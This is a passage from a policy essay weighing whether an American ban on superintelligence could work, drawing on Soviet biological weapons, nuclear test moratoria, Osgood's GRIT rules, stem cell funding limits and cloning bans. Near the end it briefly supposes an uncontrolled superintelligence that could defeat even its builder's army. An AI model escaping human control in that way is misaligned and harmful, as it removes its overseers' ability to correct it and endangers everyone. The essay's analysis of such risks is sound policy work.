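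But biologists also learned to transfer genes between organisms in the early 1970s. Leitenberg attributes the Soviet programme to a small group of senior scientists, the General Staff and the officials who ran military industry. They had a new technology to exploit and institutes to fund, whatever Nixon did. The Soviet Union had also pursued these weapons for four decades before he acted, both when no rival had a programme and when the Americans had a large one. The work continued after 1990, when Gorbachev badly needed Western goodwill and had little to gain from biological weapons.

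American intelligence agencies made the evidence harder to interpret. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, before the Central Committee's decision.

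Experts on the Soviet programme have not settled what effect the deception had. In the 2012 history, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that a false belief in American anthrax production may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. In 2014 Leitenberg testified that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Convention. Both claims can be true, since a government that has decided to cheat may still choose its weapons based on what it thinks its rival has. Leitenberg's testimony relied on interviews and on the lack of any mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but papers that late are poor evidence about a decision made in 1971.

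Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If the Soviet leadership shared their view, it was not exploiting American restraint, because it did not think there was any. A Chinese government might be just as sceptical of an American ban on ASI, especially one that left the Pentagon's position unclear.

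Continuing the American programme probably would not have held the Soviet one back either. Leitenberg says that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the American work before 1969. The Soviets had learned from two books by a scientist in the wartime American programme, and they apparently copied bomblets from published Pentagon reports. Twenty more years of American research would have given them more to copy. This is the best historical support so far for the argument that when the leading country stops, it also slows the countries following it, though Soviet scientists carried on with what they had.

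The Soviet Union would probably have built a large biological weapons programme even without Nixon's decision. The decision may have affected the programme's size and timing, but there is little evidence that it caused the programme. Critics have better evidence that the United States misjudged its rival. The National Security Council's staff wrote in October 1969 that no nation was known to consider biological weapons important to its security, when the Soviet programme was already 41 years old.

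### What made restraint cheap

Nixon's decision did the United States little harm because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, even though the Soviet Union cheated and the United States was wrong about its rival for 18 years. A country that bans ASI would also keep its nuclear weapons, but they would protect it less well from a rival with a controlled ASI, and even a one-year delay in discovering the rival's project might be too long.

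The decision was easy within the government because biological weapons had low military value. There is no similar agreement that superintelligence has little value, and Trump sees it as a prize. Leahy and Alfour would reply that a superintelligence nobody can control is worth less than anthrax. If the US government came to believe them, a ban would look much like Nixon's decision. But officials would have to judge a machine that does not exist, while the reviewers in 1969 could examine an existing arsenal and the results of field trials.

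Biological weapons and ASI are most alike in the danger they pose to their user. Nixon warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics, and campaigners say that an escaped ASI would endanger the country that built it. But the Soviet government developed biological weapons despite this danger, and continued for more than a decade after Sverdlovsk, where one killed Soviet citizens. Its scientists presumably thought they could manage the risk with vaccines, better containment and agents that do not normally spread from person to person, such as anthrax, although they also worked on smallpox, which is contagious.

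The Soviet decision to continue developing biological weapons weakens the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* that governments will refuse to build superintelligence out of self-preservation. A government can accept that a technology is dangerous and still trust its own precautions. Campaigners can answer that no germ threatened to kill everyone, so Soviet leaders had less reason to stop. But that difference would help only if leaders believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they would be hearing this from the same kind of scientists who assured the Soviet leadership that the weapons work was worth doing.

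The biological programme also had no customers. It cost $36.4 million a year, roughly $300 million in today's money and about a fifth of what the United States spent on chemical warfare. The government owned it, so Nixon could end it by order, without a new criminal law or a vote in Congress. Its scientists could move into medicine, and the Convention let drug companies go on growing microbes for vaccines. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, would have to pass a law against some of the richest companies in the world, whose investors expect to profit from more capable models. A ban on ASI alone would let those companies go on selling ordinary AI, much as drug companies kept making vaccines. If the ban also covered the precursors, as both bills do, it would interfere with products people already pay for.

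## Nuclear test moratoria and the arms withdrawals of 1991

Nixon gave up biological weapons because he had little use for them, and he did not need the Soviet Union to do the same. Nuclear weapons mattered far more to both superpowers, so a leader who showed restraint usually wanted the other side to respond in kind. Between 1958 and 1996, American and Soviet leaders several times stopped testing or withdrew nuclear weapons before any treaty required it. The other side sometimes followed within days and sometimes never did. When a rival matches a first step without a treaty, it is called reciprocated restraint. The psychologist Charles Osgood wrote rules for bringing it about through small steps.

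### Osgood's rules

Osgood's book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) named the strategy GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. He thought that each superpower's threats provoked equally threatening replies, and he wanted to run the process backwards. His main rules were:

- Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
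- Keep the early steps small enough that the country stays safe if the rival does nothing.
- Invite the rival to respond in some form, but do not demand it.
- Continue for a considerable time without a reply, even if tension rises elsewhere.
- Take larger risks only as the rival responds, and stop or retaliate if it exploits a step.

Osgood also wanted the steps to cover several fields, such as science, trade and law, and to come as a surprise. The 1987 article on GRIT in Clinton St. Quarterly, an American magazine, quotes his remark that it was "more like courtship than marriage". The size of each step is hard to get right. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), a step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

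*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one step, waits, and takes another only if the rival has matched the first. In conditional reciprocity, a state says exactly what it wants in return and acts only if it gets it. A government using GRIT might remove 50 warheads from its missiles, say that more would follow, and invite its rival to do something similar. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to remove 100 if the rival removed 100 too.

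### Test halts from 1958 to 1987

In March 1958, as public anger over radioactive fallout grew, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing, but kept the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not follow. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs, so they had more to lose by stopping. They went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union tested again in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped. Eisenhower made the American halt conditional on the Soviet one.

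The halt lasted almost three years, while the three governments tried to negotiate a comprehensive test ban but could not agree on inspections inside one another's territory. In 1959 American scientists calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which made distant seismometers look inadequate. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union cited the French tests when it resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later.

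The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest ever conducted. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while diplomats were still negotiating. A pause in AI training could end the same way. Chips and methods could accumulate during the halt and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, a danger researchers call an overhang.

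Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He was giving up little, because neither superpower had tested there since December. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. Khrushchev also accepted in principle a treaty that did not ban underground tests, an arrangement the Soviet Union had long opposed. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August.

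The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections because other countries can easily detect an explosion in the atmosphere. The exemption also let testing continue, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all of the later ones underground. Leahy and Alfour expect a ban on new data centres to fail in much the same way, because companies would put their money into better algorithms.

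In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the exchange stalled in the autumn because it had worked too well. The Soviets began offering their own initiatives, and Washington "had to reciprocate if it were not to weaken the new spirit", but feared losing control. West Germany objected, and an American election was approaching. The Belfer Center article points to later steps that Etzioni missed. Under President Johnson, both countries cut planned production of nuclear material for weapons, and Bunn and Holloway add that they withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. Cooperation ended after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated.

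Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center article says he knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, 1963 is good evidence that one well-timed step can succeed, but weak evidence that a long programme of steps would.

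Gorbachev's first test halt is the clearest failure. He stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined. The Reagan administration, which wanted to go on developing new warheads, replied that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States tested more than 20 times during the 18-month halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Gorbachev had done most of what Osgood recommended, but the United States had its own reasons to test, and better evidence of Soviet restraint did not change them.

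Gorbachev had more success with anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union had stopped testing them in 1983, and he asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration carried out a test in 1985, but Congress then cut off money for a year for tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The restriction lasted in one form or another until 1995. A legislature can therefore match a rival's restraint against the president's wishes, but this is easier when the government pays for the work, and Congress cannot stop private companies from training AI models by cutting a defence budget.

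### The American moratorium and the treaty of 1996

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to testing in October 1991, and Yeltsin extended it. A year later, Congress passed a law that allowed tests only to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable. It also banned all American testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to pay for the tests the law still allowed, and President Clinton kept the moratorium going.

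China continued testing until July 1996. France paused in 1992, resumed in 1995 and stopped permanently the following January. Clinton did not respond with American tests, showing the patience Osgood recommended. He could easily be patient because the United States had already carried out about 1,000 tests, and a few Chinese ones could not endanger its lead. An American AI ban would leave less time for patience if the lead is only the six to twelve months that Amodei estimates.

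All five of these nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, but it has never come into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it can take effect have not done so, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years after it, of which North Korea carried out six.

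This restraint has recently come under strain. At the end of 2025, Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia answered that it would test only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) describes the American evidence against China, a small seismic event in June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said it was almost certainly an explosion muffled by a large cavity, a method of concealment that had worried negotiators in 1959. China called the charge a lie. The treaty's monitoring organisation found no sign of a nuclear test, but its instruments can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. A Washington think tank found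 nothing conclusive in satellite images. A government that wants to end its restraint can therefore cite a suspected violation that nobody can prove or rule out.

### The withdrawals of September and October 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on battlefields and at sea. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. A few hundred bombs would stay in Western Europe. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert. He suggested that Gorbachev respond but did not make the withdrawals depend on his response.

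Gorbachev replied eight days later and went further. He announced the withdrawal to central bases of Soviet tactical weapons, more than 10,000 by Bunn and Holloway's estimate, and took about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Yeltsin confirmed the promises in January 1992. NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons and describes this as the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date.

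Bush acted a month after a failed coup in Moscow, when American officials feared that the Soviet government could lose control of warheads scattered across its republics. Gorbachev shared this fear and had already begun to bring some of them back to Russia. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, put more weight on Bush himself, explaining his decision with prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Susan Koch, a former American defence official, described in a 2012 study how a small group secretly prepared the initiative in about three weeks. Supporters of an AI ban would find this hard to repeat, because parliaments debate bills in public for months and supporters cannot count on having a leader with Bush's tolerance for risk.

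Nobody inspected the dismantling of tactical warheads, and no treaty on them followed. Russia still has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000, and other countries cannot tell how fully it kept its promises.

| Episode | First mover | Time until others matched it | Could rivals see compliance? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–61 | Soviet Union | About seven months | Mostly, except for small underground tests | Soviet Union resumed testing |
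| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | United States | Weeks | Yes | Treaty, with underground tests still legal |
| Test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Never | Mostly, with American seismometers from 1986 | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Test halts, 1991–96 | Soviet Union | One year for the United States, over four for China | Yes, except for very small tests | Treaty signed but never in force |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | United States | Eight days | Only in part | Large withdrawals, no treaty |

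### Why rivals matched some steps and ignored others

The visibility of a country's restraint does not explain whether its rival reciprocated. The Reagan administration had good evidence of the Soviet test halt and ignored it, while Gorbachev matched American withdrawals that he had no right to inspect. Visibility probably matters more for sustaining restraint. In 1968, for example, American satellites showed that the Soviets had stopped work on a missile defence site near Moscow when it was two-thirds complete. This made it easier for the United States to limit its own system until the two countries signed a treaty in 1972.

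Whether a rival reciprocates seems to depend mostly on what it already wanted. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in 1991 Bush and Gorbachev both wanted loose warheads under guard. Khrushchev had cut his armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and thought that economic weakness had forced them. If China banned ASI, American leaders could hardly dismiss the ban in that way, because Chinese companies want to build ASI.

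Rivals also find it easier to match a step when they have similar things to give up. When President Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, the Soviet Union had none to cancel, so he asked for other concessions. Soviet leaders proposed that both sides renounce the weapon, but he rejected this as inadequate. An American offer to stop training frontier models would raise a similar problem. China would remain behind if both countries stopped on the same day, and the United States would lose its lead if China were allowed to continue until it caught up.

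A reversible step is safer for the country that takes it but less convincing. Bush could have sent his warheads back to Europe if Gorbachev had done nothing. Gorbachev took a greater risk in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without first asking for anything. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the cuts would practically remove the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe. Bunn and Holloway credit this step with more important long-term results than any other they studied.

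Acting first also weakened Gorbachev at home. NATO made its first significant offer five months later and refused to discuss naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Soviet generals complained that he had sacrificed their security, and many who agreed with them supported the coup of August 1991. A leader who acts only if the rival does too can answer such critics more easily. Bunn and Holloway think this is one reason all but one of the successful steps from 1957 to 1972 were conditional. They also believe secret talks came before every successful conditional step taken in the 1960s after the Cuban crisis, so the two sides had partly agreed on some of these offers before announcing them.

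Their comparison probably overstates the success of conditional offers, because it omits Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985–87, which was conditional and failed. The step they consider most important, his troop cuts, was unconditional, and so were Bush's withdrawals of 1991. Making an offer conditional seems to work better for protecting a leader from domestic critics than for changing a rival's mind.

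### Designing a conditional ban on AI development

Suppose Congress wanted to apply these lessons to the pause on training large models. It could pass a conditional ban with a time limit, a published trigger for lapsing and a specific request to China:

- American companies stop training models above a set amount of compute for 18 months.
- The law asks China to adopt an equivalent limit within 12 months and to disclose its largest data centres.
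- If China agrees, the pause continues for as long as both countries keep to it. Otherwise it expires after 18 months unless Congress votes to extend it.
- The pause ends early if a named panel of intelligence officials and independent scientists certifies that a Chinese developer has overtaken the best American model.

The first year would resemble GRIT, since the United States would act without waiting for a reply. After that, the law would work like conditional reciprocity. The idea of a published trigger is at least sixty years old. *Unilateral initiatives* describes a system in which a country limits its own weapons on a public timetable and states in advance what it will do if others take advantage. The American test law of 1992 also had an end date and an exception if another country tested.

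Congress would have to specify whose behaviour could end the arrangement. In 1961 the Soviet Union cited French tests as a reason to resume its own, although France had never joined the halt. If the AI law referred only to "foreign developers", a laboratory in France or the Gulf could end an arrangement that China was honouring. If it named only China, Chinese researchers could continue the work in a third country. Congress could address this by also covering foreign projects that a Chinese company owns or pays for.

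### What each side could observe

Chinese officials could read the American law, follow prosecutions under it and notice that American companies had stopped releasing larger models. But they could not see inside a classified military project, which a law like the Sanders and Casar bill might not even cover.

The United States could find China's large data centres on satellite images, estimate their electricity use, and test any model that a Chinese company released. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground at a definite moment, while a training run can last for months without any comparable sign. American officials might learn of a violation only when the developer released the model, or never if it kept the model for internal use.

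Delay could use up most of the American lead. Suppose the lead is nine months, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the pace the Americans had kept before the pause. If American officials took four months to discover this, one to certify it and two to restart training, the lead would shrink to two months. If the lead had started at six months, China would end up a month ahead. This assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down without new American models to learn from, and that the trigger responds to hidden progress. A panel that had to wait until China overtook the United States would act even later.

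The request to China could therefore include monitoring as well as a limit. Gorbachev's decision to admit American seismologists is a useful precedent, because they did not need to see how Soviet weapons worked. AI inspectors would similarly need records of how much computation a data centre had used for training, but not copies of the models. The two governments would have to agree on how to keep those records trustworthy, because otherwise a company could disguise one large training run as several smaller ones.

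### Whether a lapse clause defeats its own purpose

Critics of a lapse clause can argue that it weakens the signal. American companies would keep their teams together and go on buying chips, ready to start again after 18 months. China might take this as proof that the United States had never meant to stop, and wait for the deadline. The fixed period also conflicts with Osgood's advice to persist even without a reply. The companies would press the panel to find a violation, since they would profit if the pause ended. The dispute over the 2020 seismic event suggests that this could easily happen when the evidence is ambiguous.

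Supporters reply that the clause limits the loss if China refuses. It also gives legislators an answer to the charge of unilateral disarmament, so a conditional ban might pass where a permanent one would fail. That would make it more useful, even though it sends a weaker signal. The deadline might even encourage China to act, since China has no reason to offer anything in return for American restraint that is already permanent. But this works only if Chinese leaders want the pause to continue. No deadline will help if they would rather race, as Reagan's officials preferred to keep testing.

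Congress could reduce the damage to the signal by making the restart gradual, so that companies had to wait several months after the deadline before training their largest models, although this would give up more of the lead. It could also have officials consult China privately before the bill passed, as American and Soviet leaders apparently did with each other in the 1960s. The officials might then learn what kind of limit China could accept and whether the request was worth making.

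A lapse clause suits a pause on training better than a ban on superintelligence. Anyone who believes that an ASI can't be controlled has no reason to build one just because China has started to. But large models below that level have military and commercial value, so falling behind in them is a real disadvantage. Congress could add an expiry date to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, along with a clause that ends the pause if China trains such models, and keep the ban on ASI unconditional.

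## American limits on embryonic stem cell research

A ban on ASI would mostly restrict private researchers. Unlike the staff of a government weapons programme, they can look for other funding, change subject or leave. Critics of a ban therefore worry about displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to another country instead of stopping. The best evidence on displacement comes from biology. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, a field that American scientists had started three years earlier. Several groups of researchers have since measured how the field changed.

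### What the 2001 rule restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, and scientists hoped to use them to replace diseased tissue. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Isolating them destroys an embryo, which many Americans consider the killing of a human being, and since the mid-1990s Congress had refused to fund any research that destroyed embryos. Once isolated, the cells keep dividing as a "line" that laboratories around the world can share.

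Bush's rule let federal grants pay for work on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. It banned no research, so scientists could still make and study new lines with money from states, companies or charities. The rule allowed the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but never funded any. But many scientists had expected more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made those lines a poor basis for treatments.

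Scientists who used both federal and private money had to do the work funded by each in separate laboratories. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he was limiting his "effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work.

President Obama reversed the rule in March 2009, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, approved the first new lines that December. Federal money still cannot pay for deriving lines from embryos.

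### How far American research fell behind

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers published from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. A significant gap between American and foreign output appeared after 2002. They rated the journals of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004, of which American teams wrote 32, foreign teams 53 and international teams 23. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average. American institutions also kept entering the field, making up 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004.

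The rule cannot fully explain this gap. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived lines that the NIH had not approved, so most foreign scientists were working with cells that Americans could study on federal grants. Other countries were also investing more in science generally, and the United States might have lost ground anyway.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) dealt with the second problem by using RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a control field. American scientists had also pioneered this method in 1998, but the rule did not affect it. The study took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each group up to 2007. Scientists usually cite the discoveries they build on, so citations are a rough measure of later work.

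Suppose foreign citations doubled in both fields, while American citations grew by 80% in RNA interference, the control field, and by 20% in stem cells. Relative to foreign citations, American citations would have fallen to 90% of their former level in RNA interference and to 60% in stem cells. Dividing 60 by 90 gives about 67%, so the estimate would be that the rule left American stem cell citations about a third lower than they would otherwise have been.

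The real shortfall in American embryonic stem cell research was 35 to 40% overall. It was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. American work was weakest in 2003, and by 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The rule alone probably doesn't explain the drop in 2001. Research takes six months to a year to reach print, so most papers published that year reported work done before the rule was announced in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration stopped considering grant applications, though they accept that something else may have affected American work from 2001. If they are right about the uncertainty, a long debate in Congress over an AI ban could discourage investment before any law passed.

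The 25 leading American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could raise private money, though this took a few years. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign collaborators also helped. Papers by Americans and foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but showed no shortfall afterwards, whereas papers by Americans alone fell most.

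### A smaller effect over the whole decade

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the limits had no significant effect on total American output by 2010. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share of those papers with its share of other stem cell research and of research on RNA interference. They also grouped the other countries by whether their policies were flexible or constrained.

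| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 of these papers in the five years after Thomson's breakthrough. Most of the total comes from later years, so even a severe American shortfall in those first five would barely affect it. The field was also so small that a few laboratories could change the early figures.

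The recovery may not have lasted. According to *The race is on*, American authors' publication rate slowed relative to that of foreign laboratories between 2008 and 2010, and fell in the final year. Obama had lifted the rule by then, so other causes probably contributed.

The bottom row of the table comes closest to showing the effect of a legal ban. The ten constrained countries, which include Germany, Italy and Japan, typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal but allowed other stem cell work. They produced 11% of the papers in the restricted field and at least 25% in each of the other fields. Cultural attitudes may account for some of the difference. Still, these countries fell much further behind than the United States, where scientists could legally continue with other funding.

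The American rule also had a more lasting effect on the work it targeted most directly, making new stem cell lines. A 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which Vakili and colleagues discuss, found that American output in this area was about 6% lower relative to Americans' performance in the field as a whole. Fewer than a tenth of papers concerned making new lines, so the loss barely affected total output.

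### State money and jobs abroad

In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem cell research. Lawsuits delayed the money, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to pay research grants. American research had already begun to recover in 2004, so state money cannot have started the recovery, though it probably helped sustain it. States provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007, and the NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 fiscal year.

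State programmes also changed where Americans did the research. Research output rose steeply in the states that had begun funding by 2006 and fell in those that never did. *Assessing state stem cell programs in the United States* (2015) examined four programmes. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes regional innovation, researchers in California and Connecticut outperformed their colleagues around the country, while those in New York and Maryland kept pace.

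Many scientists considered leaving the United States. Aaron Levine, then at Princeton University, surveyed 378 stem cell researchers and 1,029 other medical researchers in 2006. The stem cell researchers were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, Capitol Weekly reports. Levine wrote that the offers came disproportionately from countries and states with permissive policies, in a passage quoted by California Stem Cell Report (2006).

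Addresses on published papers, however, give little sign that many researchers left the country. Among stem cell researchers who moved to another city, the share going abroad rose in 2003, possibly by chance, but soon fell back. The share going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Researchers who disliked the federal rule could usually find a better place to work within the United States.

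*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules helped predict which countries these scientists preferred, but that China, despite its permissive rules, appealed mainly to American researchers who were members of the Chinese diaspora.

Work moved abroad mainly through collaboration and the growth of foreign laboratories. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, Americans worked with colleagues in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with those in countries with restrictive rules, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. An American could contribute to work on new stem cell lines while a colleague in Israel or Britain handled the cells.

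Bush's rule also encouraged some foreign competitors to invest. Vakili and colleagues quote interviews by Dominique McMahon in China, India and Brazil, where several people said that the reluctance of countries such as the United States made this a strategic field to enter. But Bush had not offered the rule as a first step for other countries to match, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban that comes with serious diplomacy.

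### Lost, delayed or displaced

Most of the measured American loss was a delay, since output fell well behind for about three years but had largely caught up by 2007, six years after the rule. In AI, a six-year shortfall could decide who leads if the American lead is as short as Amodei estimates.

Some of the research missing from the United States probably moved to other countries. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in the field's worldwide output relative to that of RNA interference research, which fits a shift between countries better than a large global loss. Their result can't rule out a modest loss, and citations don't show how soon a treatment might have arrived without the rule.

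The episode is a poor test of whether other countries slow down when the leading country stops, because the United States never fully stopped. Two thirds of the papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick examined used cell lines from Wisconsin, and Wisconsin kept supplying those lines to laboratories abroad. If Congress had banned both the research and the export of cells, foreign scientists would have lost their main material, at least until they had made enough lines of their own. An AI ban that ended the release of American models could slow other countries in a way that Bush's rule did not.

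A substitute also reduced the demand for embryos. By the time Obama lifted the rule, researchers had learned to reprogram adult cells to behave like embryonic ones (KFF Health News, *The Last Decade’s Culture Wars Drove Some States To Fund Stem Cell*). In January 2026 the NIH stopped approving new embryonic lines while it considered whether newer methods could replace them. NIH (2026) reported that its support for reprogrammed cells was rising steadily, while its support for embryonic ones had levelled off since 2019. The ISSCR, an international society of stem cell scientists, replied that continued investment in embryonic cells was essential.

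Reprogrammed cells met the moral objection because nobody had to destroy an embryo to make them. Specialised AI might similarly provide some of the benefits people expect from ASI. But a new way to build ASI itself, perhaps with much less computation, would be as dangerous as the old one.

### Why AI might respond differently

Bush withheld federal money from stem cell research, whereas Sanders and Casar would imprison people who broke their ban. Harvard could recover because private donors could legally pay for the work. Under a criminal ban, no American donor could legally do that, and no state could vote $3 billion for the work. The domestic loss would probably be larger and last longer than in stem cell research, as the record of the constrained countries also suggests.

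Stem cell research is also much easier to move than frontier AI development. A small team with incubators, microscopes and a supply of cells can set up in almost any good university. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, so relocating an AI company would take longer and be harder to hide. But AI companies have far more money than stem cell scientists ever had, and staff can copy a finished model to another country in hours.

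### Human reproductive cloning

Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison, without waiting for a global treaty. France and Germany proposed such a treaty the same year, but the United States and others wanted it to ban cloning embryos for research as well. The talks ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration. Campaigners against superintelligence could also fail to get a binding treaty if they insist that it cover every precursor.

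Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could cite this record to argue that national laws can work without a treaty if enough countries pass them.

But cloning people was also difficult and dangerous, and very few wanted to do it. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they transferred 79 embryos into surrogate mothers to obtain two live births. Infertile couples have safer ways to have children. Companies do sell clones where there is demand and the law permits it. For example, pet owners pay tens of thousands of dollars to have a dog cloned after it dies.

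Congress never banned human reproductive cloning, and many states have no ban either. But the Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that any attempt would need its permission, which it would not give, so a clinic that tried would have risked prosecution. The lack of any confirmed case in the United States may therefore reflect that risk rather than weak demand, which makes it limited evidence of what happens without a ban.

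A better test of the bans came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese rules forbade this and most scientists condemned it, but the technique was cheap and he wanted to be first. A court sent him to prison for three years. Cloning laws have probably deterred some reputable scientists and clinics, but few people have badly wanted to break them, whereas many would badly want to break a ban on superintelligence.

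## A model of two countries racing, and when stopping alone pays

Governments and companies want superintelligence far more than anyone has wanted to clone a person, so a ban would be easier to keep if they believed they were better off without it. Campaigners argue that each country has a selfish reason to stop, because it would be among the victims if it lost control of a superintelligence. Several researchers have tested this argument with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models support a pause that both countries keep. The case for one country stopping while the other continues is weaker, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping.

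### Losing control harms the builder

Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, made the self-interest argument in a 2024 essay called "The Hopium Wars", also published as *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He was attacking the "entente" strategy, in which the United States and its allies would beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. "This AGI race isn't an arms race; it's a suicide race," he said, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). The "hopium", or false hope, in the essay's title is the hope that somebody could control the result.

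If Tegmark is right that nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by winning the race, and no model is needed to decide whether to enter it. But most governments are not certain he is right. A leader who sees a 10% chance of disaster has to weigh it against the benefits of winning and the chance that a rival will take the same risk.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the belief among advocates of racing that the first country with ASI would have a decisive military advantage, and argue that this belief makes the race dangerous. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. An ASI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To give one country such an advantage, it would have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control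 it. The pressure to win would also draw researchers away from safety work.

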